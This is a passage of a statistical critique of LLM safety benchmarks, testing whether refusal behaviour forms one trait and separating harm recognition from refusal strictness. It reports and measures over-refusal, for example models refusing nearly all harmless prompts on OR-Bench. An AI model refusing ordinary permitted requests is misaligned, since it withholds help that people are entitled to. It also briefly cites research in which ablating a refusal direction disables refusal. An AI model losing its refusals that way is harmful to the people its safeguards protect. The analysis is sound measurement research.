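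High safe rates can also produce spurious factors, including the difficulty factors described earlier and factors created by a single unusual model. If one model is the only one to fail five particular prompts, the columns for those prompts are identical and correlate at 1. Factor analysis will group them together, even if the prompts have nothing else in common.

A high eigenvalue ratio on a benchmark that most models pass therefore has two possible explanations. It could reflect a common trait, and the evidence for that trait would be stronger because low variation should make it harder to find. It could also reflect a few permissive models, which can account for most of the variation when most other models are nearly perfect. Repeating the analysis without the permissive models can help show which explanation is right.

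### Why small Q3 values cannot show what θ is

Zhang and colleagues recognised that high refusal rates could make a benchmark look more unidimensional than it is. They argued that this had not happened on MultiJail, partly because the average Q3 within categories was far below 0.2. But a low Q3 doesn't rule out an effect from a general habit of refusing. Q3 is calculated from the residuals left after accounting for θ, and θ already includes any habit that affects all the prompts.

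The algebra makes this clear. Let h be a model's ability to recognise harm and s its refusal strictness, both in log-odds. On a harmful prompt, both make a safe response more likely:

P(safe) = σ(a(h + s − b))

Responses to harmful prompts depend on h and s only through their sum, h + s, which the fitted θ estimates. A pool of models that differ only in h can therefore produce exactly the same responses as a pool that differ only in s, and the residuals and Q3 values would then be the same too. Adding more harmful prompts wouldn't separate h from s, because they all depend on the same sum. Q3 would detect strictness as a separate dimension only if some harmful prompts depended on it more than others.

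An experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues shows how a general habit of caution can raise θ. They gave models a system prompt that said they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then tested them on 196 HarmBench prompts. When the instruction applied to every prompt, θ rose by a median of 1.69 in log-odds, and by as much as 3.94. They also computed a person-fit statistic, which measures how unlikely a model's responses are given its estimated θ. At a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary models, the statistic flagged only 35% of these uniformly cautious runs, but 90% of runs in which the instruction applied only to the model's weakest category. Person-fit is computed from one model's responses to many prompts, and Q3 from many models' responses to pairs of prompts, but both measure departures from what θ predicts, and uniform caution mostly changes θ itself.

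Small Q3 values are evidence against large category traits beyond the common one, but smaller traits can exist even when Q3 values are small. In the invented pool with 18 unrelated recognition skills, two prompts from the same category would have a Q3 of only about 0.01, assuming one response per prompt and equally difficult prompts. The value is this low partly because habitual refusals hide much of the variation in skill.

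Separating h from s requires prompts on which they have opposite effects. For a harmless prompt, where answering is the correct response, recognising that it is harmless helps and strictness hurts:

P(answers) = σ(a(h − s − b))

The invented models below have the same θ on harmful prompts. The table uses a = 1 for every prompt, b = 1 for the harmful prompt and b = 0 for the harmless one.

| Model | Recognition h | Strictness s | Refuses the harmful prompt | Answers the harmless prompt |
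|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

A benchmark containing only harmful prompts would give D and E the same expected score, however long it was, but adding harmless prompts would make their expected scores differ. The equations assume that a model uses the same ability to recognise harmful and harmless requests. If it uses two separate abilities, which is possible, measuring both well would take many prompts of each kind.

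## The MultiJail study: evidence for one dominant dimension

Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain why language models give more unsafe answers in some languages than in others. They planned to place every model on one safety scale, which only makes sense if MultiJail's 18 harm categories measure the same trait. They concluded from a factor analysis that the categories do. They call safety "primarily unidimensional" in the abstract but just "unidimensional" in a section heading.

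### The models and the judge

Each of the 61 model configurations answered 3,150 prompts ten times, which makes about 1.9 million responses. The configurations are based on 16 models from five developers.

| Developer | Models | Configurations | Unsafe responses, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 12 | 4.2–6.6% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 5 | 2.3–4.4% |
| Google | 6 | 24 | 3.5–11.8% |
| xAI (Grok) | 4 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% |
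| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% |

To check the GPT-5.2 judge, two people graded 300 of the answers. They agreed with the judge on whether an answer was safe in 93% and 97% of cases. Cohen's κ, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.80 and 0.83. Native speakers graded only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers. For other languages, the graders relied on Google Translate.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also regraded 9,450 answers, and agreement among all three judges was substantial (Fleiss' κ of 0.75). But those answers came from only three configurations, too few for a factor analysis, so they can't show whether the dominant dimension would still appear with a different judge.

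### One trait across categories, but not across languages

Zhang and colleagues extended the 2PL model to cover ten languages. For configuration j, prompt i and language L,

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

αᵢ is the prompt's discrimination and βᵢ is its difficulty in English. γL makes all prompts in a language harder or easier, and τᵢL does the same for one prompt in one language, for example because of a bad translation. δⱼL lets a configuration be more or less safe in a language than it is in English. γL, τᵢL and δⱼL are all zero for English.

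The δ terms give each configuration a separate level of safety in every language, so the claim of a single dimension applies to harm categories and not to languages. These terms seem necessary, because a single θ per configuration could not produce the opposite patterns across languages found in the data. Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, including all of Grok's and DeepSeek's, whereas OpenAI's models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. The eight Grok configurations that answer without first reasoning gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of prompts in English but 18.8% in Bengali.

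A model that doesn't understand a prompt might also get a safe grade. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok in English and three languages with less training data. Removing answers that showed Grok hadn't understood the prompt changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point, so misunderstanding does not explain why Grok was safer outside English.

They also tested whether extra dimensions were hidden in τ. Language and harm category together explained only 8.2% of the variance in τ, so most of it is specific to individual prompts. This is a useful check on the difficulty estimates, but it can't show whether models differ on more than one trait, because τ is the same for every model.

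### Why they collected ten responses per prompt

Zhang and colleagues chose ten passes, meaning ten responses to each prompt, because combining more passes increased the share of variance explained by the first component in their factor analysis of the response matrix. That share was 24% with one pass, 73% with ten and over 85% with thirty or more.

A standard formula for the effect of averaging gives similar figures. If a trait accounts for a share s of the variance in single responses and everything else is independent noise, its share after averaging k responses is

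ks / (1 + (k − 1)s)

With s = 0.24, the share is 76% for ten passes and 90% for thirty, so a single pass can make a strong common trait look weak.

This rise justifies the ten passes, but it isn't in itself evidence that MultiJail has a single dimension, because averaging removes noise however many traits there are. In an invented example, a main trait accounts for 24% of the variance in single responses, a second trait for 5%, and noise for the rest. Averaging over ten passes raises the main trait's share to 66% and the second trait's to 14%, so the first component grows steeply even though there are two traits.

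Extra passes measure the same 16 models more precisely but don't add models, and the number of models limits how well an analyst can estimate the correlations between categories.

### The factor results

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on XSafety, a multilingual benchmark by Wenxuan Wang and colleagues, using 53 configurations and one pass per prompt. They describe the support for a single dimension as weaker on this benchmark. The last column of the table is a new calculation. It gives the correlation between two factors that would produce the reported eigenvalue ratio if the categories formed two equal blocks with correlations of 0.7 within each block.

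| Benchmark | Categories | Passes | KMO | Eigenvalue ratio | Two factors correlated at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 18 | 10 | 0.942 | 7.37 | 0.80 |
| XSafety | 14 | 1 | 0.897 | 3.31 | 0.57 |

Both ratios exceed the cut-off of 3 that Zhang and colleagues set, but XSafety's ratio only just does and would fall below a cut-off of 4. The KMO values are also high, but a benchmark with several factors could produce them too.

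The MultiJail ratio is clearly evidence of a dominant dimension, but it can't distinguish one trait from two closely related ones. Suppose a single trait makes all 18 categories correlate at 0.6. Without sampling error, the ratio would be 28. With 61 independent models, chance would raise the second eigenvalue and reduce the ratio to about 13, and with 16 models the ratio would be 7 or 8. The reported 7.37 is therefore about what one trait would produce in 16 models, but also about what two traits correlated at 0.80 would produce in a very large pool. Comparing the second eigenvalue with the third, or with eigenvalues simulated from a one-trait model with the same repeated rows, would help show which explanation is right.

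This comparison assumes that the columns were category rates, which the paper does not make clear. The paper reports a KMO, and the usual formula doesn't work for a table with 61 rows and 315 prompt columns, so either the columns were categories or there were more rows, such as one for each configuration in each language.

The choice also affects how to read the XSafety result. If the columns were single prompts, the lower ratio could come largely from noise, since XSafety had only one pass. If they were categories, noise is less likely and a real second dimension more plausible, because XSafety has 3,080 prompts across its ten languages, or about 220 per category. At a safe rate of 90%, chance would move a category's rate by only about 2 percentage points. One possible source of a second dimension is goal hijacking, an XSafety category that describes a way of attacking a model rather than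 a harmful topic.

### How much of the dimension is Grok?

The unsafe rates in the first table suggest that a few Grok configurations have a large influence on the first factor. As a rough calculation, suppose that the eight non-reasoning configurations average 25% unsafe answers across all languages. Suppose the other 53 average 5%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. These are assumed figures, chosen to be compatible with the published ranges. In squared percentage points, the gap between the groups then contributes

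(8/61) × (53/61) × 20² = 45.6

to the variance in overall unsafe rates, and the differences among the other 53 contribute (53/61) × 2.5² = 5.4. About 89% of the variance would separate two Grok models from everything else.

If this gap dominates the first factor, that factor is little evidence that the remaining 14 models can be ranked on one trait. Testing this would require repeating the factor analysis without the eight configurations, which Zhang and colleagues do not report doing. They refit only the IRT model with one setting per model, and they kept Grok in the pool.

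That refit does support some of their other findings. For example, 37.5% of the 16 models were least safe in English, compared with 36.1% of the 61 configurations. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the extra settings add information because a model often responds differently to the same prompt under different settings. That is a reasonable argument for using them to estimate prompt difficulty, but the important differences for a factor analysis are those between models.

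*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology research, warns against treating repeated outputs of one model as independent participants. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers with very few independent models treat their results as descriptions of those models. By that standard, the ratio of 7.37 describes 16 models from five developers, and a claim about safety in language models generally would require a wider pool of models.

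### What the Q3 gap shows

Zhang and colleagues used Yen's Q3 to check whether high refusal rates had exaggerated the single dimension. The average Q3 was 0.0267 for pairs of prompts in the same category and 0.0035 for pairs in different categories. They point out that 0.0267 is well below 0.2, but that threshold is for single pairs and is of little use for judging an average. The difference between the averages, 0.0232, is more informative. If category traits cause it, they explain about 2% of the residual variance on average.

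Although 2% sounds negligible, chance accounts for most of the variance in single responses. For a prompt with a safe rate of 90%, a category trait whose standard deviation is t in log-odds gives a Q3 of roughly

0.9 × 0.1 × t²

Setting this equal to 0.0232 gives t = 0.51. A model that would normally give unsafe answers to 10% of such prompts would give them to about 16% if it were one standard deviation worse on the category trait, and to about 6% if it were one standard deviation better. An evaluator choosing a model for a sensitive use might well care about that difference. The calculation assumes that the residuals came from single responses. If Zhang and colleagues averaged the ten passes first, less of the residual variance would be due to chance, and the same Q3 would imply a weaker category trait.

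The reported effect size has a similar problem. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual values. Here it is 0.21, which is small by convention. Dividing the difference, 0.0232, by the unrounded d, 0.2117, gives a standard deviation of about 0.11 for individual Q3 values. Much of that spread could be sampling noise. With more independent models, the noise would shrink and d would rise, even if the category traits stayed the same.

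The standard deviation of 0.11 also suggests that the Q3 calculation used more than 61 rows, perhaps by treating each configuration in each language as a row. With 61 independent rows, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.13, or more if some rows were near-copies. If the residuals also came from the full multilingual model, the δ terms would already have removed differences between languages.

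The p-value for the difference was about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶, or nearly 16 standard errors. An ordinary t-test would give this result if about 6,400 of the 49,455 pairs of prompts shared a category and the test treated all the pairs as independent. But each prompt belongs to 314 pairs, so one unusual prompt can affect many Q3 values, and all the values depend on the same 16 models. The p-value therefore greatly overstates the certainty, though the difference would still be about five standard errors if the true standard error were three times as large.

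So there is probably some real dependence within categories, which is evidence against strict local independence but compatible with one dominant dimension. Paraphrased prompts could produce this dependence even if there were no category traits.

The average could also hide one strong category trait. If about 6,400 pairs share a category, their excess Q3 adds up to 6,400 × 0.0232, or 148. A category of 40 prompts has 780 pairs, so a trait that explained 19% of the residual variance in that category would produce the same total, even with no other category traits. Separate averages for each category would distinguish this case from 18 weak category traits, but Zhang and colleagues report only the overall averages.

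### Kendall's W and Friedman's test

Zhang and colleagues' other check was Kendall's W, which measures how closely several rankings of the same things agree. Each of m configurations ranks n categories from least safe to safest. If Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks given to category i, and R̄ is the average of these sums, then

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every category has the same rank sum. The table shows an invented example with three models and four categories. Rank 1 is the category in which a model is least safe.

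| Model (invented) | Weapons | Fraud | Theft | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| G | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| H | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of ranks | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

The average sum is 7.5, and the squared differences from it add up to 35. W is therefore 12 × 35 / (9 × 60), or 0.78. The models agree fairly closely, mainly because all three are safest on self-harm.

Friedman's test uses the same ranks to check whether the categories' rank sums differ more than chance would explain. Its statistic is

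χ² = m(n − 1)W

For MultiJail, 61 × 17 × 0.4648 = 482.0, which matches the value Zhang and colleagues report. The test therefore counted all 61 configurations as independent. If W were the same for the 16 models alone, χ² would be 126, still far above the 5% threshold of 27.6, so some categories are clearly harder than others.

The Friedman result doesn't help to count dimensions, because categories can differ in difficulty even if the benchmark measures a single trait. Zhang and colleagues take the W of 0.465 as confirmation that models vary in category-specific difficulty instead of refusing uniformly, but W can't rule out a general habit of refusing. In a hypothetical pool, every model gives unsafe answers to 30% of the weapons prompts it assesses and 10% of the fraud prompts it assesses, but refuses some share of all prompts without assessing them. A model that assesses 90% of prompts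 has unsafe rates of 27% and 9%, and one that assesses 20% has rates of 6% and 2%. Every model in the pool is less safe on weapons, so W is 1, even though the models differ only in how often they refuse without assessing the prompt.

A W of 0.465 means that the rankings of two configurations correlate at about 0.46 on average. If one trait drove all the responses and the prompts had equal discriminations, every configuration would have much the same ranking, apart from noise and differences in the mix of prompts, and W would be close to 1 with enough data. On its face, the low value is evidence against a single trait.

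Unequal discriminations are another possible explanation, because they allow a single trait to produce opposite rankings of the prompt categories in different models. Zhang and colleagues estimated discriminations from 0.27 to 8.11, so the curves for different prompts cross. Suppose the fraud prompts have a discrimination of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0, and the weapons prompts have a discrimination of 3 and a difficulty of 0.5. A model with θ = 2 is then safer on weapons (a 0.99 probability of a safe response, against 0.73), while a model with θ = −1 is safer on fraud (0.38 against 0.01). Simulating responses from the fitted one-trait model would show how much disagreement to expect from this effect and from noise.

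The rankings vary much more for some categories than others. Almost all configurations were safest on attempts to obtain personal information. For animal abuse, fraud, and bullying, the middle half of the configurations' ranks spanned ten places out of 18. These categories would be good places to look for separate traits, although ranks can also be unstable when safe rates are close.

### What the predictions test

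Zhang and colleagues also tested how well their IRT model predicts responses left out of the fitting. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe response gets a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With 20% of the responses left out at random, the full model reached 0.940, the model without τ reached 0.888, and using each prompt's average safe rate in each language gave 0.896.

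These results show that the one-trait model is useful, but none of the alternatives gave language models separate traits for different harm categories. A one-trait model can predict well and still predict worse than one with several traits. Stewart and colleagues made that comparison on HarmBench and found that one dimension was not enough.

When Zhang and colleagues left out all the models from one developer, the prompt averages had a higher AUC than the IRT model (0.863 against 0.834). They explain that the IRT model then has no responses to use in estimating θ for the missing models. Much of the predictive accuracy evidently comes from knowing which prompts are hard, and this would be true whether the benchmark measured one trait or several.

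The estimates of θ were also very reliable, with a correlation of 0.995 between two halves of the data. This shows that the data measure θ precisely, but a score that blends several traits can be just as reliable.

### Refusal directions inside models

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models refuse different kinds of harm "mainly through a shared mechanism", and cite research on how models work internally as support. As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A direction is a pattern in those numbers that researchers can strengthen or remove. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that removing one such direction largely disabled refusal, while adding it made models refuse harmless requests.

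Later work found a more complicated structure. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Wollschläger and colleagues looked for sets of directions in which every combination controls refusal, and found sets with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. These dimensions need not correspond to harm categories, since all the directions in a set affect the same general behaviour. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this work and a 2025 study by Wenbo Pan and colleagues that found secondary safety directions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such directions could explain the remaining gaps in particular harm categories.

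*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals due to a lack of ability or an unclear request. But steering a model along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of features, plus others that affect the style of refusal. These results would fit a dominant dimension with smaller category effects.

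The evidence is also mixed on whether one refusal direction works across languages. According to *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), Xinpeng Wang and colleagues found that a refusal direction found in English worked in 14 languages. That paper's own experiments indicate that this holds only in some model architectures, and that in others the features related to safety are more closely tied to the language of the prompt.

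Finding a single refusal direction in every model would not show that a benchmark is unidimensional, because a direction describes how one model works, while latent traits describe how models differ. Every model could refuse through one direction while some developers train their models mainly to recognise weapons requests and others mainly to recognise fraud. The models' safe rates on weapons and fraud would then vary separately, and explaining the response matrix would take two traits. Conversely, each model could have a separate mechanism for each of 18 categories, but factor analysis would still find one dominant trait if developers who train heavily on one category also train heavily on the rest.

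Zhang and colleagues tested only closed models, so they could not examine activations to see which mechanisms the models use. They list this as a limitation and leave a comparison with open models to future work.

The research on directions may be more useful for interpreting θ than for counting traits. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Under some attacks, a model still represented a request as harmful but no longer refused it. If recognising harm and refusing are separate processes inside a model, a high θ on MultiJail could reflect strength in either.

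## What happens when harmless prompts are added

Harmless prompts that look dangerous can separate a model's skill at recognising harm from its strictness in refusing, because skill raises its score on these prompts and strictness lowers it. Several studies have included such prompts.

### Recognition and strictness as separate numbers

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people detect something from how readily they report it. Let H be the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses and F the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. Then

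d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

A higher d′ means the model is better at distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts, and a lower c means it refuses more readily. In an invented example, model J refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, and model K refuses 98% and 30%. Both have a d′ of about 2.6, but c is 0 for J and −0.76 for K. A benchmark with only harmful prompts would rank K above J, although K is no better at telling the prompts apart.

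The earlier model of recognition (h) and refusal strictness (s) leads to the same two numbers if a normal curve replaces the logistic one. With difficulties b₁ for harmful prompts and b₀ for harmless ones, z(H) = h + s − b₁ and z(F) = s − h + b₀, so

d′ = 2h − b₁ − b₀

c = −s + (b₁ − b₀)/2

Strictness cancels out of d′, and recognition cancels out of c.

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same prompts under system prompts with different priorities, such as refusing, answering or asking for clarification. After allowing for the other variables, the type of system prompt explained 29% of the variance in c but only 8% of the variance in d′. All 13 models refused more readily when the system prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering, and their average c was lower (0.30 rather than 0.55). At a d′ of 2.4, that difference would raise refusals of harmful prompts from 74% to 82%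 and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

This is good evidence that strictness can change while recognition stays nearly the same. Models differ in more than strictness, though, since d′ also varied greatly among them. The results for the three proprietary models are less certain, because each answered only 28 to 30 requests, compared with 850 for each open-weight model.

### What the sign of the correlation shows

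The same algebra predicts how scores on harmful and harmless prompts should correlate. A benchmark of harmful prompts measures h + s, and one of harmless prompts, with answering scored as 1, measures h − s. Their covariance is

var(h) − var(s)

whether or not h and s are related. A negative correlation therefore means that models differ more in strictness than in recognition. If h and s are unrelated, the correlation itself is

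(var(h) − var(s)) / (var(h) + var(s))

In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found that, among 32 models that are now old, those that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Scoring answers to harmless prompts as 1 changes the correlation to −0.89, which would mean that strictness varied about 17 times as much as recognition.

The trade-off does not appear in every study. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions and matching harmless ones. The rank correlation between violation rate and over-refusal rate was only −0.10, which could be due to chance. The paper concludes that the models with few violations did not avoid them by refusing indiscriminately. The low over-refusal rates, 11.9% on average, support that conclusion better than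 the correlation does, because in the algebra above a correlation near zero means that recognition and strictness vary by similar amounts. Strictness could therefore still account for half of the differences in violation rates.

### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

The suite that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed includes OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts from the OR-Bench project. They collected one response per prompt from up to 192 models. After removing prompts with no usable variation, they had 5,067 items.

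| Benchmark | Items | Prompts | Judge | Main factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 296 | Harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | 438 | Harmful | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | 676 | Harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 | Harmless but dangerous-looking | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| Do-Not-Answer | 802 | Harmful | Classifier | Truthfulness |
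| TruthfulQA | 817 | Questions that invite common falsehoods | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | 520 | Harmful | String match | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | 200 | Health requests | String match | Contextual harm |

The factor analysis used the 134 language models with a valid score on every item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate 2PL model to each benchmark, which gave each language model eight values of θ. They then factor-analysed the correlations between these eight sets of values. This avoids much of the noise in correlations between single prompts, but it assumes that each benchmark measures one trait. The analysis can therefore show how the benchmarks are related, but not whether the categories within a benchmark measure different things.

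One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%. Two fit indices helped to choose the number of factors. Both use χ², which measures the mismatch between the observed correlations and those the factors reproduce, and df, the number of correlations minus the number of free parameters.

- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is √((χ² − df) / (df(N − 1))), the misfit per degree of freedom in a sample of N; values below 0.06 usually count as a close fit.
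- The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀), where χ²₀ and df₀ belong to a model in which no variables correlate; values above 0.95 usually count as acceptable.

The one-factor model clearly fails, with an RMSEA of 0.32. With 134 models and 20 degrees of freedom, that implies a χ² of about 290, whereas a correct factor model would give about 20. The CFI was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three.

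### One factor with two ends

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.89 between their values of θ. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77). If h and s are unrelated, these negative correlations would mean that strictness varies five to eight times as much as recognition.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted multidimensional IRT (MIRT) models directly to individual prompts. MIRT gives each test-taker several latent traits and each prompt a discrimination on each trait. In the one-dimensional version, the average loadings were +0.92 for HarmBench, +0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. Harmless prompts therefore don't automatically add a dimension, because one trait can fit both harmful and harmless prompts if the discrimination is negative for one of the two sets.

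The harmless prompts change what that dimension means. A general skill at recognising harm would raise scores on OR-Bench-Hard, whereas a readiness to refuse would lower them, as happened here. "Refusal strictness" is therefore a better name for the factor than "safety". Without OR-Bench-Hard, the correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench could easily be mistaken for evidence of a general skill at recognising harm. The dominant dimension in MultiJail could also be refusal strictness, but no one has yet tested this by giving those 61 configurations harmless prompts as well.

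Recognition did not appear as a separate factor, but this is weak evidence that models don't differ in it. The HarmBench θ accounts for at most 0.77², or 59%, of the variance in the OR-Bench-Hard θ. The other 41% could include differences in recognition, effects specific to OR-Bench-Hard, and error. Separating these would require at least one more over-refusal benchmark, preferably with prompts from a different source.

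The way Cui and colleagues made OR-Bench-Hard may also exaggerate the trade-off. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones, and kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. From these, they chose for the Hard set only prompts that several of the largest or newest models had refused. By their estimate, about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the safety check were still harmful. That is about 1,440 of the 80,000 prompts in the full collection, more than the whole Hard set. Because models tend to refuse harmful prompts, choosing prompts that models had refused would favour these mistakes, so the share in the Hard set could be well above 1.8%. A model that correctly refused such a prompt would get a 0, which would lower the correlation with HarmBench even if models didn't differ in strictness.

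### What reversing one benchmark does to an average

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show how the negative correlation affects composite scores. They averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then tested whether 25 adaptively chosen items could reproduce the ranking of held-out models on the full composite. The rank correlation between the estimated and full composite scores was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that refusing its harmless prompts raised the score.

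The three pairwise correlations explain most of this gain. If each benchmark has a variance of 1, the variance of their sum is

3 + 2(0.89 − 0.77 − 0.67) = 1.9

Reversing OR-Bench-Hard changes the signs of the last two correlations and raises the variance between models to 7.7, about four times its previous value, while the noise from using only 25 items stays much the same. A similar change occurred with all eight benchmarks. With 25 randomly chosen items, reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the rank correlation from 0.65 to 0.82, more than any of the item-selection methods did.

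Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call composites incoherent when they mix directions. That seems too harsh, because the original direction is the one most evaluators would want. If h is recognition and s is strictness, the original sum is 2(h + s) + (h − s) = 3h + s, while the reversed sum is 2(h + s) − (h − s) = h + 3s. Reversing the sign makes the score easier to estimate by turning it into a measure of strictness, on which a model that refuses everything gets the top score. With equal weight on harmful and harmless prompts, strictness would cancel out of the original version, leaving 2h. That score is still meaningful, though it will be hard to estimate from a few items if models differ little in recognition.

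Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* weights harmless and harmful prompts equally, with 150 of each answered by 26 models. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B both average exactly 0.50, the score for refusing everything. Cui and colleagues found that Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard and Llama 2 70B refused 96.0%. A model that answered everything would also average 0.50, so evaluators still need to report the two halves separately to show whether a model refuses too much or too little. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also recommend reporting distinct abilities separately.

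### Two factors or three

There is strong evidence for more than one factor, but not for exactly three. The three-factor model uses 21 free parameters to reproduce 28 correlations, which leaves only seven degrees of freedom for testing the fit. A high CFI is therefore weaker evidence for the model than it would be with more benchmarks. RMSEA never met the standard for a close fit, and parallel analysis supported three factors in one version and two in the other.

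The MIRT models fitted to single prompts don't settle the question either. The table shows how much each extra dimension improved the log-likelihood of responses from models left out of the fitting, along with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters. A lower BIC is better.

| Dimensions | Gain in held-out log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 582,104 |
| 2 | 14,718 | 570,869 |
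| 3 | 6,794 | 573,025 |
| 4 | 2,286 | 582,976 |

BIC is best with two dimensions, but prediction keeps improving up to four. Over about 677,000 responses, the geometric mean of the probability that the model assigned to each response was 66.0% with one dimension, 67.4% with two, 68.1% with three and 68.4% with four. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion and acknowledge that they can't decide between two and three.

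The extra factors are also weak evidence on whether harm categories measure separate traits. One of them is truthfulness, which is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01). A suite that tests both refusals and factual accuracy could easily need two factors even if all its harm categories measured the same thing. Do-Not-Answer's place in the truthfulness factor is puzzling, since its prompts are requests a model should refuse. In a forum post about the study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they "eyeballed" the factor names and that the names need more validation.

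"Contextual harm" is the least secure factor because it depends on a single correlation of 0.58, between AdvBench and Health-ORSC. Health-ORSC also fits the name poorly. Zhang, Huang and colleagues designed it to measure over-refusal (*Health-ORSC-Bench*, 2026), and its 31,920 prompts are harmless rewrites of 2,306 harmful health requests. If answering them scored 1, Health-ORSC should correlate negatively with strictness, as OR-Bench-Hard does. Instead, the contextual-harm factor correlates with strictness at +0.65. The 200 Health-ORSC prompts in the suite may have come from the harmful originals, or refusing the harmless ones may have scored 1. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not state which prompts they used or which response scored 1.

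String matching may have helped to create this factor, as noted earlier, but this is only an inference, and it works only if refusing scores 1 on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC. String matching looks for stock refusal phrases and misses refusals worded differently. In that case, a model that words its refusals unusually loses points on both benchmarks, which raises their correlation. If answering scores 1 on Health-ORSC instead, the same error lowers the AdvBench score but raises the Health-ORSC score, which would weaken the correlation.

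The effect could also be small. Cui and colleagues found that keyword matching differed from GPT-4's judgements by only 2.4% for one model and 1.2% for another. But those models date from 2024. Newer models more often give a cautious partial answer than an outright refusal, and partial answers are harder to classify with a phrase list.

### Strictness can vary by subject

Over-refusal may itself have several dimensions. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested 30 models on about 1,000 harmless health prompts that at least ten of the models had refused. The table shows the refusal rates of three of the models in two of the seven prompt categories.

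| Model | Biological and chemical harm | Mental abuse | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 83 | 38 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21 | 62 | 47 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 26 | 79 | 61 |

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro refused a similar share of prompts overall, but Claude refused four times as many of the biological and chemical prompts as Gemini and far fewer of the mental abuse prompts. If refusals in both categories rose with a single strictness trait, the stricter model would refuse more in both. With roughly 120 prompts in the first category and 270 in the second, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

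Developers may have trained their models to be careful about different subjects. That would produce separate traits on harmful prompts as well, but a single θ per benchmark would hide them. To find them, an analyst would have to run the factor analysis on category scores within each benchmark, for both harmful and harmless prompts.

### When harmless prompts follow reasoning instead

*BenchMIRT* (2026), a second large study, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), found a different role for harmless prompts. It applied MIRT to 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six testing general reasoning and ten testing safety. Without information about what each benchmark was meant to test, the method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named safety and general reasoning.

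The table gives the size of each benchmark's correlation with each of the two dimensions. It omits the signs because the direction of a fitted dimension is arbitrary, and higher scores on the published safety dimension appear to mean less safety.

| Benchmark | Safety | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| HarmBench | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| XSTest | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.06 | 0.85 |
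| WMDP (dangerous knowledge) | 0.21 | 0.89 |

WildJailbreak contains both harmful jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. The harmful prompts aligned with the safety dimension, while the harmless ones leaned towards general reasoning. Only 250 of the 2,250 prompts are harmless, so they have little effect on a plain average. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on Ai2's own models, gives the harmful and harmless parts equal weight, so each harmless prompt counts eight times as much as a harmful one. The same responses can therefore produce scores that mix the two dimensions in quite different proportions.

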